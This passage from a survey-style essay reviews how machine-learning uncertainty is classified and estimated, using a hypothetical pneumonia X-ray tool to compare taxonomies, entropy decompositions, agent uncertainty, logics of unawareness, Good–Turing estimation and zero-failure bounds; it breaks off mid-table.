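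Their remedy starts when a model still does badly after training on much more data. The developers should then suspect a hidden class and pay for a new measurement. They try several candidate measurements on a sample of patients and keep the one that most improves a model that is allowed to abstain. After retraining, the cases that remain doubtful go to a person, who may recognise that they belong together. This works only if the model's confident answers are safe, which Lakkaraju and colleagues deny. Zhang, Zhao and Zhou argue that without a CT scan even an expert could not give the true label, so asking one about confident answers would not help. A hospital doesn't know in advance which situation it is in, so it would need to check some confident answers as well as investigate the doubtful ones.

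### By source

Kläs and Vollmer (2018) sort uncertainty by its source. Model fit covers the errors that remain when the input is clean and the tool is used in the setting it was built for. Data quality covers the extra uncertainty from a poor input, such as a blurred X-ray. Scope compliance concerns whether the tool is being used in its intended setting. For example, a child's X-ray is outside the scope of a tool built for adults.

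Developers can measure model fit with ordinary test data. For data quality, they can record how blurred or badly exposed each test image is and calculate the error rate at each level. Scope has to be checked at the time of use, for instance by looking at the patient's age and the make of the scanner, and this check works only for conditions that somebody thought to write down. The work is convenient to divide, because the development team can measure fit before release, the radiographer can notice a blurred exposure, and the hospital's software can refuse an image whose record gives the patient's age as six.

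Later schemes of this type have more categories. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (Zhang, Yue and He, 2026) classifies uncertainty in a system of several language-model programs that interprets heart scans. It separates uncertainty about the model, the data, the inference drawn from both, and how people interpret the result. The last category is a useful addition because a cardiologist could misread a report even if the system had made no mistake. For example, "increased chamber size" means different things for an infant and an adult.

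The paper describes its four types as conceptually independent, but its examples overlap. Applying a system trained on detailed adult scans to children's scans from a handheld device counts as uncertainty about the model. An adult-trained model that reports 95% confidence for a child counts as uncertainty about the inference. A new ultrasound machine that gives higher readings counts as uncertainty about the data. In all three cases, the system is used under conditions that differ from its training, so a hospital that logged such failures by type would split one problem across three lists. Kläs and Vollmer's coarser scheme puts all three under scope.

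### By reducibility

The division of uncertainty into aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible) is much older than machine learning, where it is now the standard classification. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, cite the example of a weather forecaster, who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may give a best estimate of 20% from very little data.

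They concede that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who has to decide immediately. But it matters for the next step. If the X-ray tool's uncertainty is epistemic, the developers should collect more images similar to the uncertain one. If it is aleatoric, collecting more would waste money, and the hospital should pass such cases to a radiologist. To test this classification, the developers can retrain the tool on more data and see whether the uncertainty shrinks.

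To measure the two parts separately, developers need a model that can represent doubt about its own probabilities. They often use an ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Each member gives its own probability of pneumonia, p. Entropy turns a probability into an amount of uncertainty:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is 0 bits when p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 0.5. The usual formula then splits the ensemble's uncertainty in two:

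entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty. Researchers interpret the average entropy as the aleatoric part, since it measures the uncertainty within each ensemble member's prediction. They interpret the mutual information, which measures how much the members' predictions differ, as the epistemic part.

| Members' probabilities of pneumonia | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
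|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.81 bit | 0.72 bit | 0.09 bit |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 bit | 0.08 bit | 0 |

The averaged prediction is 0.5 in both of the first two rows, so a user who saw only that number could not tell the cases apart. The average can be 0.5 because both members predict 50%, agreeing that either answer is equally likely for the image, or because one predicts 0% and the other 100%. In the second case, the members have learned different things from the same data, and more data might show which is right.

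Suppose the patient in the last row has clear lungs, so both members are wrong. The total is still 0.08 bit and the epistemic part is still zero, because the formula doesn't use the true label. Members of an ensemble usually share their training data, and if that data contains a misleading scanner mark, all of them can learn to rely on it. Their agreement then reflects the training data more than the patient's condition.

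### Do the measures behave as they should?

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, listed properties that any sensible measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should have, and checked the entropy formula against them. Mutual information, the formula's measure of epistemic uncertainty, fails three of these. Epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the model knows nothing, should not change if the model's range of plausible probabilities moves up or down without changing width, and should not fall when that range spreads out around the same average.

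Statisticians often represent complete ignorance by treating every probability of pneumonia between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. For this belief, the formula gives a total uncertainty of 1 bit, but assigns 0.72 of it to the aleatoric part and only 0.28 to the epistemic part. The ensemble with members at 0 and 1 gets a full bit of epistemic uncertainty, although it rules out every probability in between and so represents more knowledge. Shifting a range without changing its width also changes the epistemic part, which is 0.04 bit for a belief spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.08 bit for one spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85.

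They also object to treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Before any training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two measures share a scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero, even for a highly random task. They conclude that subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty gives at best a lower bound on the real aleatoric uncertainty.

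The experiments used two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), with models trained on between 1% and 100% of the images. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew. It should not have, because the amount of chance in the images does not depend on how many of them a model has seen. Shrinking the images to about three pixels by three made accuracy collapse, but the epistemic estimate mostly stayed close to its usual low level. Total uncertainty behaved fairly sensibly throughout, so the problem was in how it was split into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

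Defenders of mutual information can answer that it helps to choose which images to label. If the tool's only candidate predictions for an image are that it is certainly pneumonia and that it is certainly not, a single trustworthy label would settle the matter, so the image deserves the top score in a queue for labelling. Wimmer and colleagues accept this and do not dispute the mathematics. They point out that researchers first proposed the decomposition for this purpose, but they object to treating disagreement as ignorance. Their objection seems right, and it limits how a hospital can use mutual information. The score may help to decide which images to send to an expert for labelling, but a low score is no reason to trust an answer. Researchers have since proposed replacements, including the label-by-label measures in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024).

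### Do methods separate the two in practice?

A measure with awkward theoretical properties might still sort real images well. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) reimplemented nineteen methods for estimating uncertainty and compared them on thirteen tasks. Their main dataset was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and all the methods started from the same pretrained network. Twelve of them produce a spread of predictions that the entropy formula can split.

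If the split worked, an image could score high on one part and low on the other. Across the twelve methods, however, the two scores gave nearly the same information. Their rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet, so a model has also had less chance to learn about them. Using a different decomposition formula, the paper estimated this unavoidable share at no more than 0.45 and concluded that the rest comes from the formulas.

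They then compared the methods' estimates with independent evidence about each kind of uncertainty. For aleatoric uncertainty, they used photographs that several people had labelled and treated disagreement between the labellers as the true uncertainty. Almost all methods' estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with this disagreement. For epistemic uncertainty, they mixed normal photographs with artificially corrupted ones and checked which methods gave higher estimates for the corrupted ones. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation, did best. However, it had been trained on corruptions of the same severity, and it lost its advantage when the severity changed.

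Yet the Mahalanobis score was unrelated to human disagreement, so it pairs well with a score that does track disagreement. Its rank correlation with the entropy of an ordinary network was only 0.15. Two separately built estimators can therefore come close to separating the two kinds of uncertainty, although one formula applied to one model does not.

The benchmark is also encouraging for anyone who needs only total uncertainty. Most methods were about equally good at giving wrong answers higher uncertainty than right ones. On ImageNet they still did this well when image corruption pushed accuracy below 25%. On CIFAR-10 the uncertainty estimates deteriorated along with accuracy, which is a reason not to assume either result holds for X-rays without a new test. Mucsányi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two classification datasets and only models with plenty of training data.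 A small hospital dataset would leave more epistemic uncertainty to detect, and the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty might work differently there.

### Is the division coherent?

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers disagree about what to estimate, a problem that better estimators would not solve. Michael Kirchhof also worked on the benchmark, so the two papers are not entirely independent, but this argument doesn't rely on the benchmark's numbers. Their example is a belief that the probability is either 0 or 1. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement consider it to be at its maximum here. Those who define it by the number of remaining explanations consider it close to its minimum, since only two remain. Those who define it by distance from the training data cannot say how high it is without knowing what that data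 was.

Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. If developers fit a straight line to points that follow a curve, errors remain however many points they collect. Some researchers therefore count these errors as aleatoric. Others say they are not aleatoric, because a curved model would remove them. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) divides the lack of knowledge into model uncertainty, which is doubt about which type of model to fit, and approximation uncertainty, which is doubt about how close the fitted model comes to the best one of its type.

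The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the inputs. *JUCAL* (2026) keeps the two categories but says that developers can reduce aleatoric uncertainty by measuring something extra about each case. In the lung cancer example, no model could separate cancer from pneumonia given only a cough and shortness of breath, so the doubt is aleatoric, but a CT scan may remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore irreducible only for a given set of measurements and, on some definitions, a given type of model.

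*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are used for too many different quantities. "Aleatoric" can mean the scatter in the training data, the scatter in the evaluation data, the average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions, or the doubt that would remain if the model could learn from unlimited data. These can all have different values. The average entropy is only an estimate of the doubt that would remain, and it can be badly wrong.

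One proposal starts from the decision. Someone specifies how bad each mistake would be, the model's probabilities give the expected loss of each action, and the uncertainty is the expected loss of the best action. This uncertainty is the variance when the loss is squared error, and the entropy when the loss is a logarithmic penalty on predicted probabilities. The reducible part is the amount by which further data would lower the expected loss.

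Suppose that leaving a pneumonia untreated is ten times as bad as giving antibiotics to someone who does not need them. At a probability p of pneumonia, treating has an expected loss of 1 − p and not treating has an expected loss of 10p. When p is 50%, the doctor should treat, and the expected loss is 0.5. When p is about 9%, both actions have an expected loss of about 0.91, which is the highest expected loss the better action can have. Ranking the images by entropy would put the 50% one first in the queue for a second opinion, but the doctor has more reason to send the 9% one.

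This approach removes much of the confusion over definitions, but someone must put numbers on the harm. It does not detect confident errors. If the tool assigns a 99% probability to disease and the patient's lungs are clear, the expected loss of treating is still 0.01, because it is calculated from the tool's own probabilities. Bickford Smith and colleagues state that an action that is optimal in this sense may be bad if those probabilities are wrong. They treat measured performance as a separate quantity, which needs evidence from outside the model.

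The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" can still be useful. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction has helped in structured tasks such as classification. It is also clear what a developer means by asking, "Would more images of this kind help?" Problems arise when developers treat a number from the formula as the answer to that question.

### Ontological uncertainty

Fitting a straight line to a curve is one example of choosing the wrong variables, categories or type of model. Wimmer and colleagues mention this mistake as a further source of epistemic uncertainty, and say that analysts often leave it out because it is hard to treat formally. Other authors treat it as a third category, ontological uncertainty.

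*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) is a recent defence of the category. Fauriat discloses that a language model wrote the prose under his direction. His central claim is that whatever an analysis leaves out does not widen its error bars. He retells an old story about a turkey that is fed every morning and grows more confident each day that it will be fed the next, until it is slaughtered for a holiday. The turkey's statistics were sound for the events it had categories for, but it had no category for slaughter.

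Fauriat lists different treatments for the three kinds. Analysts model aleatoric uncertainty with probability distributions and reduce epistemic uncertainty with data or better models. For ontological uncertainty, he mostly recommends habits, such as imagining before a launch that the project has failed and asking why, inviting hostile reviewers, and considering more scenarios. For the X-ray tool, this could mean asking a radiographer to look through the training images and point out anything odd.

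He goes too far when he says the problem is invisible from inside the analysis. Zhang, Zhao and Zhou's missing lung cancer class is ontological uncertainty in his sense, but there was a sign of it in the analysis, because the model kept doing badly however much data it got. On ImageNet, uncertainty estimates also still picked out errors in images far more corrupted than the training images. His claim fits confident errors much better. The scanner mark raises the test score, so nothing prompts the developers to question their choice of variables, and somebody else has to supply the new idea.

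The name "ontological" can also mislead, because Zhang, Yue and He use it for uncertainty that belongs to the world and would remain even with complete information. Their main example is random noise in ultrasound, which Fauriat would call aleatoric. The discussion below uses Fauriat's definition of ontological uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the variables, categories and type of model fit the problem.

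### Language-model agents

A more basic problem with language models is that the entropy formula needs several members that can disagree, while a company that offers a language model normally runs a single trained version. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that with one member the mutual information is zero, so the formula attributes all the uncertainty to chance, even when the model lacks a fact it could have looked up. Researchers work around this with approximations, such as training several small add-ons to the same model.

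Classification is more complicated still for agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, for example by searching the web, running programs and writing to other agents. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, argue that most research on uncertainty still examines single questions and answers. Lin and colleagues build on that work, sorting 120 papers by the source of uncertainty, the method of estimating it and the stage of the agent's work. They list five sources and match each to a response.

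| Source | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | The user's instruction has several reasonable readings | Ask the user |
| Epistemic | The model lacks a fact or has an outdated one | Look it up, or pass the task on |
| Tools and environment | Search results contradict each other | Repeat the query or check another source |
| Accumulated | A misread file early on spoils later steps | Go back or make a new plan |
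| Between agents | Several agents agree because they share the same mistake | Weigh their claims and keep the dissenting ones |

The examples show that the old terms have moved far from their original meanings. An ambiguous instruction counts as aleatoric uncertainty, which is supposed to be irreducible, yet the recommended response is to reduce it by asking a question. Kirchhof and colleagues use the same case to argue that the two categories lose their meaning in conversation, because uncertainty that looks like chance becomes missing knowledge once the program can ask. Lin and colleagues keep both labels because they lead to different actions. This is a reasonable defence, but it means the labels now describe what to do next.

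The accumulated source is the most substantial addition, because an agent can be well calibrated at every step and badly calibrated over the whole task. The paper proves this with a coin. An agent takes two steps and succeeds at the task only if both succeed. Each step succeeds half the time, and the agent reports 50% confidence at each, so it is perfectly calibrated step by step. Multiplying the confidences gives 25% for the task. If both steps succeed when the coin lands heads, the true rate is 50%. If the first needs heads and the second needs tails, it is 0%. In general, for steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ,

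P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

For two steps that each succeed 90% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, this gives an 85.5% chance that both succeed, compared with 81% from multiplying the two rates. The proof assumes that the agent cannot repair a failed step, but real agents sometimes can. In ALFWorld, a simulated environment for testing agents, step outcomes were positively correlated in both models tested. Multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated the agents' reliability at every length beyond a few steps. Across the paper's experiments, which covered four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a crude predictor that used only the current step number.

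Lin and colleagues admit that their list of sources mixes levels. Aleatoric and epistemic describe the kind of uncertainty, while the other three describe where it enters or how it spreads, so one case can have two labels. For example, uncertainty from a search engine that returns unreliable results is a tool problem, but it is also aleatoric from the agent's point of view at that step, and the agent may be able to reduce it by searching again. This overlap would matter for a program that had to choose one response from the table, but it matters little for indexing papers, which can carry several tags.

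### One X-ray under four schemes

The tool labels the patient with the broken hip and clear lungs "pneumonia, 94%" because of the scanner mark. Each scheme classifies this case differently. The last row applies to a hypothetical ensemble in which every member has learned to rely on the mark and gives 94%.

| Scheme | Where the X-ray goes | Test the scheme suggests | Would the test find the problem? |
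|---|---|---|---|
| By error | Unknown unknown | Ask a radiologist to check confident answers | Yes, if the sample includes enough bedside patients without pneumonia |
| By class | Known known class, since "no pneumonia" has thousands of examples | Withhold a disease and see whether the tool rejects it | No |
| By source | Model fit, since the image is sharp and comes from the intended hospital | Score the tool on held-out images from that hospital | No, the marks raise the score |
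| By reducibility | Aleatoric, at 0.33 bit with no disagreement | See whether more data of the same kind reduces the doubt | No, the new images carry the mark too |

The last label is clearly the wrong description. Training the tool on images from a hospital with different scanners could make it ignore the mark, so the uncertainty is epistemic by definition, even though the formula counts all of it as aleatoric. Fauriat would call the case ontological because the developers never considered the scanner as a variable, and his hostile reviewer might well find that omission.

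The new disease gets almost the opposite labels. Suppose the tool answers "pneumonia, 55%" for the first patient with it. This is a known unknown by error, because the answer is wrong and the confidence is low. It is an unknown unknown by class, because the tool had no examples or description of the disease, and a failure of scope by source. Two developers could therefore both report testing for unknown unknowns, one by checking confident answers and the other by withholding a disease from training, and each would miss the failure the other was looking for.

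## What can be proved and estimated about unknown unknowns

Logicians and economists have worked out how much people can know about their own unknown unknowns. Statisticians can estimate how often people will discover new ones, even though nobody can name them yet.

### Ignorance of one's own ignorance

Fine (2017), in *Ignorance of ignorance*, starts from a simple definition. A person is ignorant whether p if she knows neither that p is true nor that it is false. With K for "she knows that", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", this is

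Ip = ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p

Most people are ignorant in this sense whether it is raining in London right now, and they know that they are. Fine's name for the other case is Rumsfeld ignorance. A person is Rumsfeld ignorant of p if she is ignorant whether p and does not know that she is:

Ip ∧ ¬K(Ip)

If p is "the X-ray tool relies on the scanner mark", developers who have never thought about scanner marks are Rumsfeld ignorant of p. So are developers who wrongly believe that the tool ignores the marks, because they don't know the truth and don't realise it. The definition therefore covers both unawareness and false conviction, which Smithson separates.

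Nobody can know of a particular p that she is Rumsfeld ignorant of it. If she did, she would know both that she is ignorant whether p and that she does not know she is ignorant whether p. But whatever a person knows is true, so she would not know that she is ignorant whether p, which is a contradiction. A team that writes "the tool may rely on scanner marks" under "unknown unknowns" in its risk register has put the entry in the wrong column, because it became a known unknown when somebody thought of it.

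Fine's main result is that a person cannot know about her own second-order ignorance, in which she is ignorant whether she is ignorant whether p. The proof needs a further assumption, that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. Logicians call the resulting system S4. In S4, a person who knows whether p also knows that she is not ignorant about it. Anyone with second-order ignorance must therefore be ignorant whether p, and by definition she does not know that she is, so she is Rumsfeld ignorant. If she knew about her second-order ignorance, she would also know about her Rumsfeld ignorance, which is impossible. The same reasoning applies at every higher level, so for any p, a person in S4 either knows whether p, knows that she is ignorant whether p, or is ignorant at every level.

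The extra assumption is controversial, because a nervous student may know the date of a battle without knowing that she knows it. Fine shows that without the assumption, a person can consistently know that she is second-order ignorant. The proof about Rumsfeld ignorance still holds, because it doesn't use the assumption. A stronger system, S5, is unsuitable here because it assumes that people always know what they do not know, which rules out unknown unknowns.

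Fine also extends the S4 result to whole subjects, such as which candidates will win seats in the Senate. If a subject consists of a finite list of statements, nobody can know that they are second-order ignorant about at least one of them. This is a stronger limit than being unable to identify which one. The proof removes statements from the list one at a time, so it does not apply to an infinite list.

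Fan (2024), in *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance*, points out that Rumsfeld ignorance is not really a separate notion. Using "∨" for "or" and "→" for "if … then", it is equivalent to

Ip ∧ (IIp ∨ I(p → Ip))

and this formula contains only plain ignorance. According to Fan, the equivalence makes some of Fine's results trivial, though it does not make them false. It depends on "know" having the same meaning in both halves of the definition. If "know" stands for knowledge in one half and for true belief in the other, for example, the notion may no longer reduce to plain ignorance.

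Carrara, Chiffi and colleagues, in *We Don't Know We Don't Know*, reply to Fine that people can still justifiably assert what they cannot know. In their logic, an assertion is justified if a proof of its content exists, whether or not the ignorant person ever learns of the proof. They admit that it would be puzzling for one person to have both a proof of something and a proof that she does not know it, so they assign the proof to an idealised subject and the ignorance to an ordinary inquirer. This does not help a developer list her own unknown unknowns, but it fits the hospital better, where a radiologist can assert on good evidence that the developers have no idea what the scanner mark means.

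### The unawareness theorem

Economists study unawareness separately from false belief, partly because two parties cannot write a contract clause about an event that neither has thought of. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) mentions the economist Hart, who planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations would rule out the driveway he wanted.

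Economists usually represent uncertainty as a set of possible states of the world. An event is a subset of these states, and a person knows an event if it holds in every state she considers possible. Dekel and colleagues adapt a Sherlock Holmes story to test whether such a model can represent unawareness. A human intruder would make the dog bark, and a canine intruder would make the cat howl. The model has three states: a human intruder, a canine intruder and no intruder. Watson would know what either noise meant, but he draws no conclusion from silence, so he still considers all three states possible.

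On a silent night, Watson does not know that there was a human intruder. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know this, because he has not ruled out the state in which the dog barks and he knows there was an intruder. So he seems to be unaware of the human intruder.

However, the model implies that Watson is aware of being unaware of a human intruder. This is absurd, because a person can plausibly know that she is missing something, but not exactly what it is. The result follows because Watson is unaware of a human intruder only in the silent state, so "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is the same event as "nobody came". He never knows that nobody came, and in every state he knows that he doesn't know it, so he counts as aware of that event.

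Dekel and colleagues then ask whether a better model of the same type could avoid this. They propose three axioms:

- Plausibility: someone who is unaware of an event does not know that it has happened, and does not know that she does not know.
- KU introspection: she never knows that she is unaware of a particular event.
- AU introspection: if she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

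Suppose that Ann is unaware of an event E. By AU introspection, she is unaware of being unaware of E. Plausibility then implies that she does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of E. But by KU introspection, "Ann does not know that she is unaware of E" is true in every state, so in this model it is a tautology. There is therefore a tautology that Ann does not know. If U(E) is the set of states in which she is unaware of E, and Ω is the set of all states, the argument is

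U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω)

where "⊆" means that whenever the left side holds, so does the right. Standard models assume that people know all tautologies. Under that assumption, Ann cannot be unaware of anything.

Weakening the assumption does not help much. If people instead know whatever follows from what they know, then Ann, who does not know the tautology, cannot know anything else, because every event implies the tautology. Dekel and colleagues also try a very mild assumption, that a person who is aware of an event knows trivial truths about it, such as "E implies E". Under this assumption, anyone unaware of one event is unaware of every event and knows nothing.

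The theorem applies to the familiar practice of describing uncertainty with a set of probabilities over a fixed list of outcomes. These probabilities can represent uncertainty about which outcome will occur, but not the possibility that an outcome is missing from the list. For example, the X-ray tool assigns probabilities only to "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and no choice of those probabilities can represent a new disease.

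### An objection and a repair

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, accept the earlier paper's mathematics but reject the claim in its title. They distinguish real states, which represent situations the analyst wants to describe, from states that show only what somebody considers possible. For instance, an analyst who studies rational people who doubt each other's rationality has to include states in which they behave irrationally, but she does not predict that they will. Fritz and Lederman see no reason why the three axioms should hold in states that are not real. They construct a model with three states, one of them real. At the real state, all three axioms hold and the person knows every tautology, but she is still unaware of an event. KU introspection fails only in a state that is not real.

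They then prove a new impossibility theorem, whose axioms need to hold only at real states. Many researchers assume that anyone aware of "not p" is aware of p, and that anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of each part. But in these models, p is the same event as "p and a tautology", so someone aware of p is also aware of the tautology. The tautology is the negation of a contradiction, so she is aware of the contradiction too. For any q, the contradiction is the same event as "the contradiction and q", so she is aware of every q.

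Fritz and Lederman avoid this problem by distinguishing three meanings of "aware": attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process a sentence about it. They argue that the assumption about "p and q" is wrong for the first two, and that standard models may therefore suit both. The distinction is also useful for the X-ray tool. Its developers have every concept they need to think about scanner marks, so one question from a radiologist would be enough to direct their attention to the marks. Nobody could ask such a question about a disease that medicine has not described, because nobody has the concept of it.

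They also doubt that the plausibility axiom holds for attention. People know that there are more than four stars in the universe even when they are not thinking about the number of stars, so this fact is literally an unknown known.

Li (2008), in *Information Structures with Unawareness*, repairs the models differently, by giving each person their own state space. Each state in the full space is a combination of answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, and a person's own space leaves out the questions they are unaware of. In one of Li's examples, Charlie listens for rain but has occasional episodes of deafness that he is never aware of. The full space has four states, because it may or may not be raining and Charlie may or may not be deaf. His own space has only two, rain and no rain. During an episode, he realises only that he cannot tell whether it is raining.

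Charlie knows that it is either raining or not, but he doesn't know that he is either deaf or not, because his space doesn't include the question of whether he is deaf. Li therefore assumes only that people know the tautologies they are aware of, not all tautologies. Under this weaker assumption, the 1998 theorem no longer rules out unawareness, because a person can know her own space while being ignorant of the full one.

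In this model, people can learn from a question even when it contains no claim. Watson already knew that the dog had not barked. If someone had asked him whether there could have been an intruder, the question would have entered his space, and he would have seen at once that there had been none. The X-ray tool's developers are in a similar position because they already have the marked images in their files.

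Li also suggests how unawareness differs from giving something a probability of zero. Suppose somebody tells Charlie that he may have a hearing problem. If he was unaware of the possibility, he could now give it any probability, but if he had already considered it and given it zero, he would learn nothing new from the remark and should keep the probability at zero. Li adds that a more elaborate probability model might still imitate unawareness.

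### Knowing that something is missing

People often know that they are unaware of something. In *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a family doctor who sends a patient to a cancer specialist. The doctor knows there are things that could help which the specialist is aware of and he is not, but he cannot name one. Halpern and Rêgo add "there exists" to a logic of knowledge and awareness so that they can distinguish "he knows that there is something he is unaware of" from "there is something that he knows he is unaware of". In their logic, the first can be true when the second is false.

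Another of their examples involves an investor and a broker. The broker is aware that Amazon will announce a huge rise in earnings, and he knows that the investor is not. The investor knows that the broker is aware of something he is not, but cannot name it. Their first logic did not allow a person to be unsure whether she was aware of everything. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) corrected this by allowing each possible world to have its own language, so that she can consider it possible both that there is more to express and that there is not.

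Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, concludes that a rational person cannot know whether she knows everything, which seems to conflict with this. He proves that she can never know that she fails to know Ω, the set of all states. If she knew this, it would have to be true. But knowing anything implies knowing Ω, because every event implies Ω, so it would also have to be false. Rathke interprets knowing Ω as knowing everything. In a standard model, however, a person can know Ω and nothing else, since Ω is only the tautology. His theorem therefore doesn't rule out the doctor's kind of knowledge. He argues more convincingly that learning about an old gap shows only that one's earlier knowledge was incomplete. After the developers learn about the scanner mark, they still cannot tell whether more surprises remain.

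Whether a development team can strictly know that it has unknown unknowns depends on the definition. If they are Rumsfeld ignorance about a finite list of statements, Fine's result in S4 shows that the team cannot know it has them. If they are things outside the team's awareness, with no fixed list, Halpern and Rêgo's logic allows the team to know it has some. On either definition, as Smithson argued, the team cannot name its own unknown unknowns, but outsiders may be able to.

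### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

Statisticians can estimate how likely the next case is to bring a surprise without saying what the surprise will be. The method is called Good–Turing estimation, after I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing, whom he credited with the idea. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) gives the formula in its simplest form. If s types have each appeared exactly once in a sample of n cases, then

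chance that the next case is of a new type ≈ s / n

Suppose the hospital has checked 10,000 of the X-ray tool's answers and sorted the failures by type. Some types, such as blurred images, occurred many times, and 12 types occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next case is a failure of a new type is 12 / 10,000 = 0.12%, or about one case in 830.

If we remove any one case from the sample, its type still appears among the other 9,999 unless it is one of the 12 one-off failures. So 12 cases in 10,000 would have been new to someone who had seen all the others, and the next case should be new about as often. The method doesn't require a list of possible failures or knowledge of how many remain. It estimates how likely a new failure is but not how severe it would be, so the failures in that 0.12% could be harmless or fatal.

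In simulations with 100 categories, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the estimate closely tracked the true chance of a new category, whether the categories were equally common or a few dominated. It became steadier as the sample grew, but even 10,000 cases leave considerable room for error. If the count of 12 varies as counts of rare, independent events usually do, a rough 95% range is 0.06% to 0.21%. According to the k-means++ paper, a rule for stopping a search can stop too early if it relies on this estimate alone.

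A guarantee that holds for every possible mix of types is much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies Good–Turing to facts that appear once in training data and cites a guarantee of this kind, whose margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases. At 10,000 cases and the usual levels of confidence, the margin is at least two percentage points, many times larger than the 0.12% it applies to.

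The result also depends on how the team sorts its failures. If the team labels all 12 one-off failures "artefacts in the image", they become one type seen 12 times. No type has then appeared exactly once, so the estimate falls to zero even though the tool has not changed. Finer categories can likewise raise the estimate. A team should therefore settle on its categories before it counts, or report how the estimate changes under several groupings. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a similar check for software, in which testers vary the unit they sample and see whether the estimates stay consistent. It also proposes testing the estimators on artificial programs for which the right answer is known.

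### Uses in software testing

Fuzzing is a testing method in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs and feeds them to software to make it fail. Marcel Böhme treated this as a search for new species, and used s / n to bound the risk that a fuzzing campaign had missed a bug and to decide when to stop. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) applies the same formula to beta testing, in which volunteers use the software before its general release. The bound then concerns the next thing a user will do, which is what a company about to release the software wants to know about, rather than the next input a fuzzer will generate.

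Both uses have difficulties. A greybox fuzzer chooses inputs based on the results of earlier ones, so its cases are not independent draws from a fixed source. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites an earlier study which found that existing estimates significantly understate the remaining risk in such campaigns. In beta testing, one bug can hide another. *An Upper Bound* compares each bug to a closed door. Until developers fix the bug, testers cannot reach the rooms behind the door, so any bugs there cannot appear in the sample. A repair can therefore expose failures that the estimate did not include.

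In machine learning, *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts Good–Turing to conditions of use. It covers conditions with too few examples to support reliable performance as well as those with none, and it connects the result to decisions about when a model should abstain. For the X-ray tool, a condition might be a combination of scanner, age group and patient position. Counting conditions is easier than counting failures because nobody has to work out whether each answer was right. But developers must choose which conditions to record, and the developers in the invented hospital would not have thought to include the scanner.

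### When a test finds no failures

If no type of failure has appeared exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, which is too optimistic for any finite test. When a test has found no failures at all, statisticians use a different calculation. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time is

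p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If a tool has no failures in 3,000 trials, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on its failure rate. A tool with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the trials without a failure. The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be far lower.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact numbers of failure-free trials needed to bound the failure rate at 10%, 1% and 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the bounds for two sizes of test suite used to check AI models for harmful outputs. The last column expresses each bound as failures per 100,000 cases.

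| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 10,000 |
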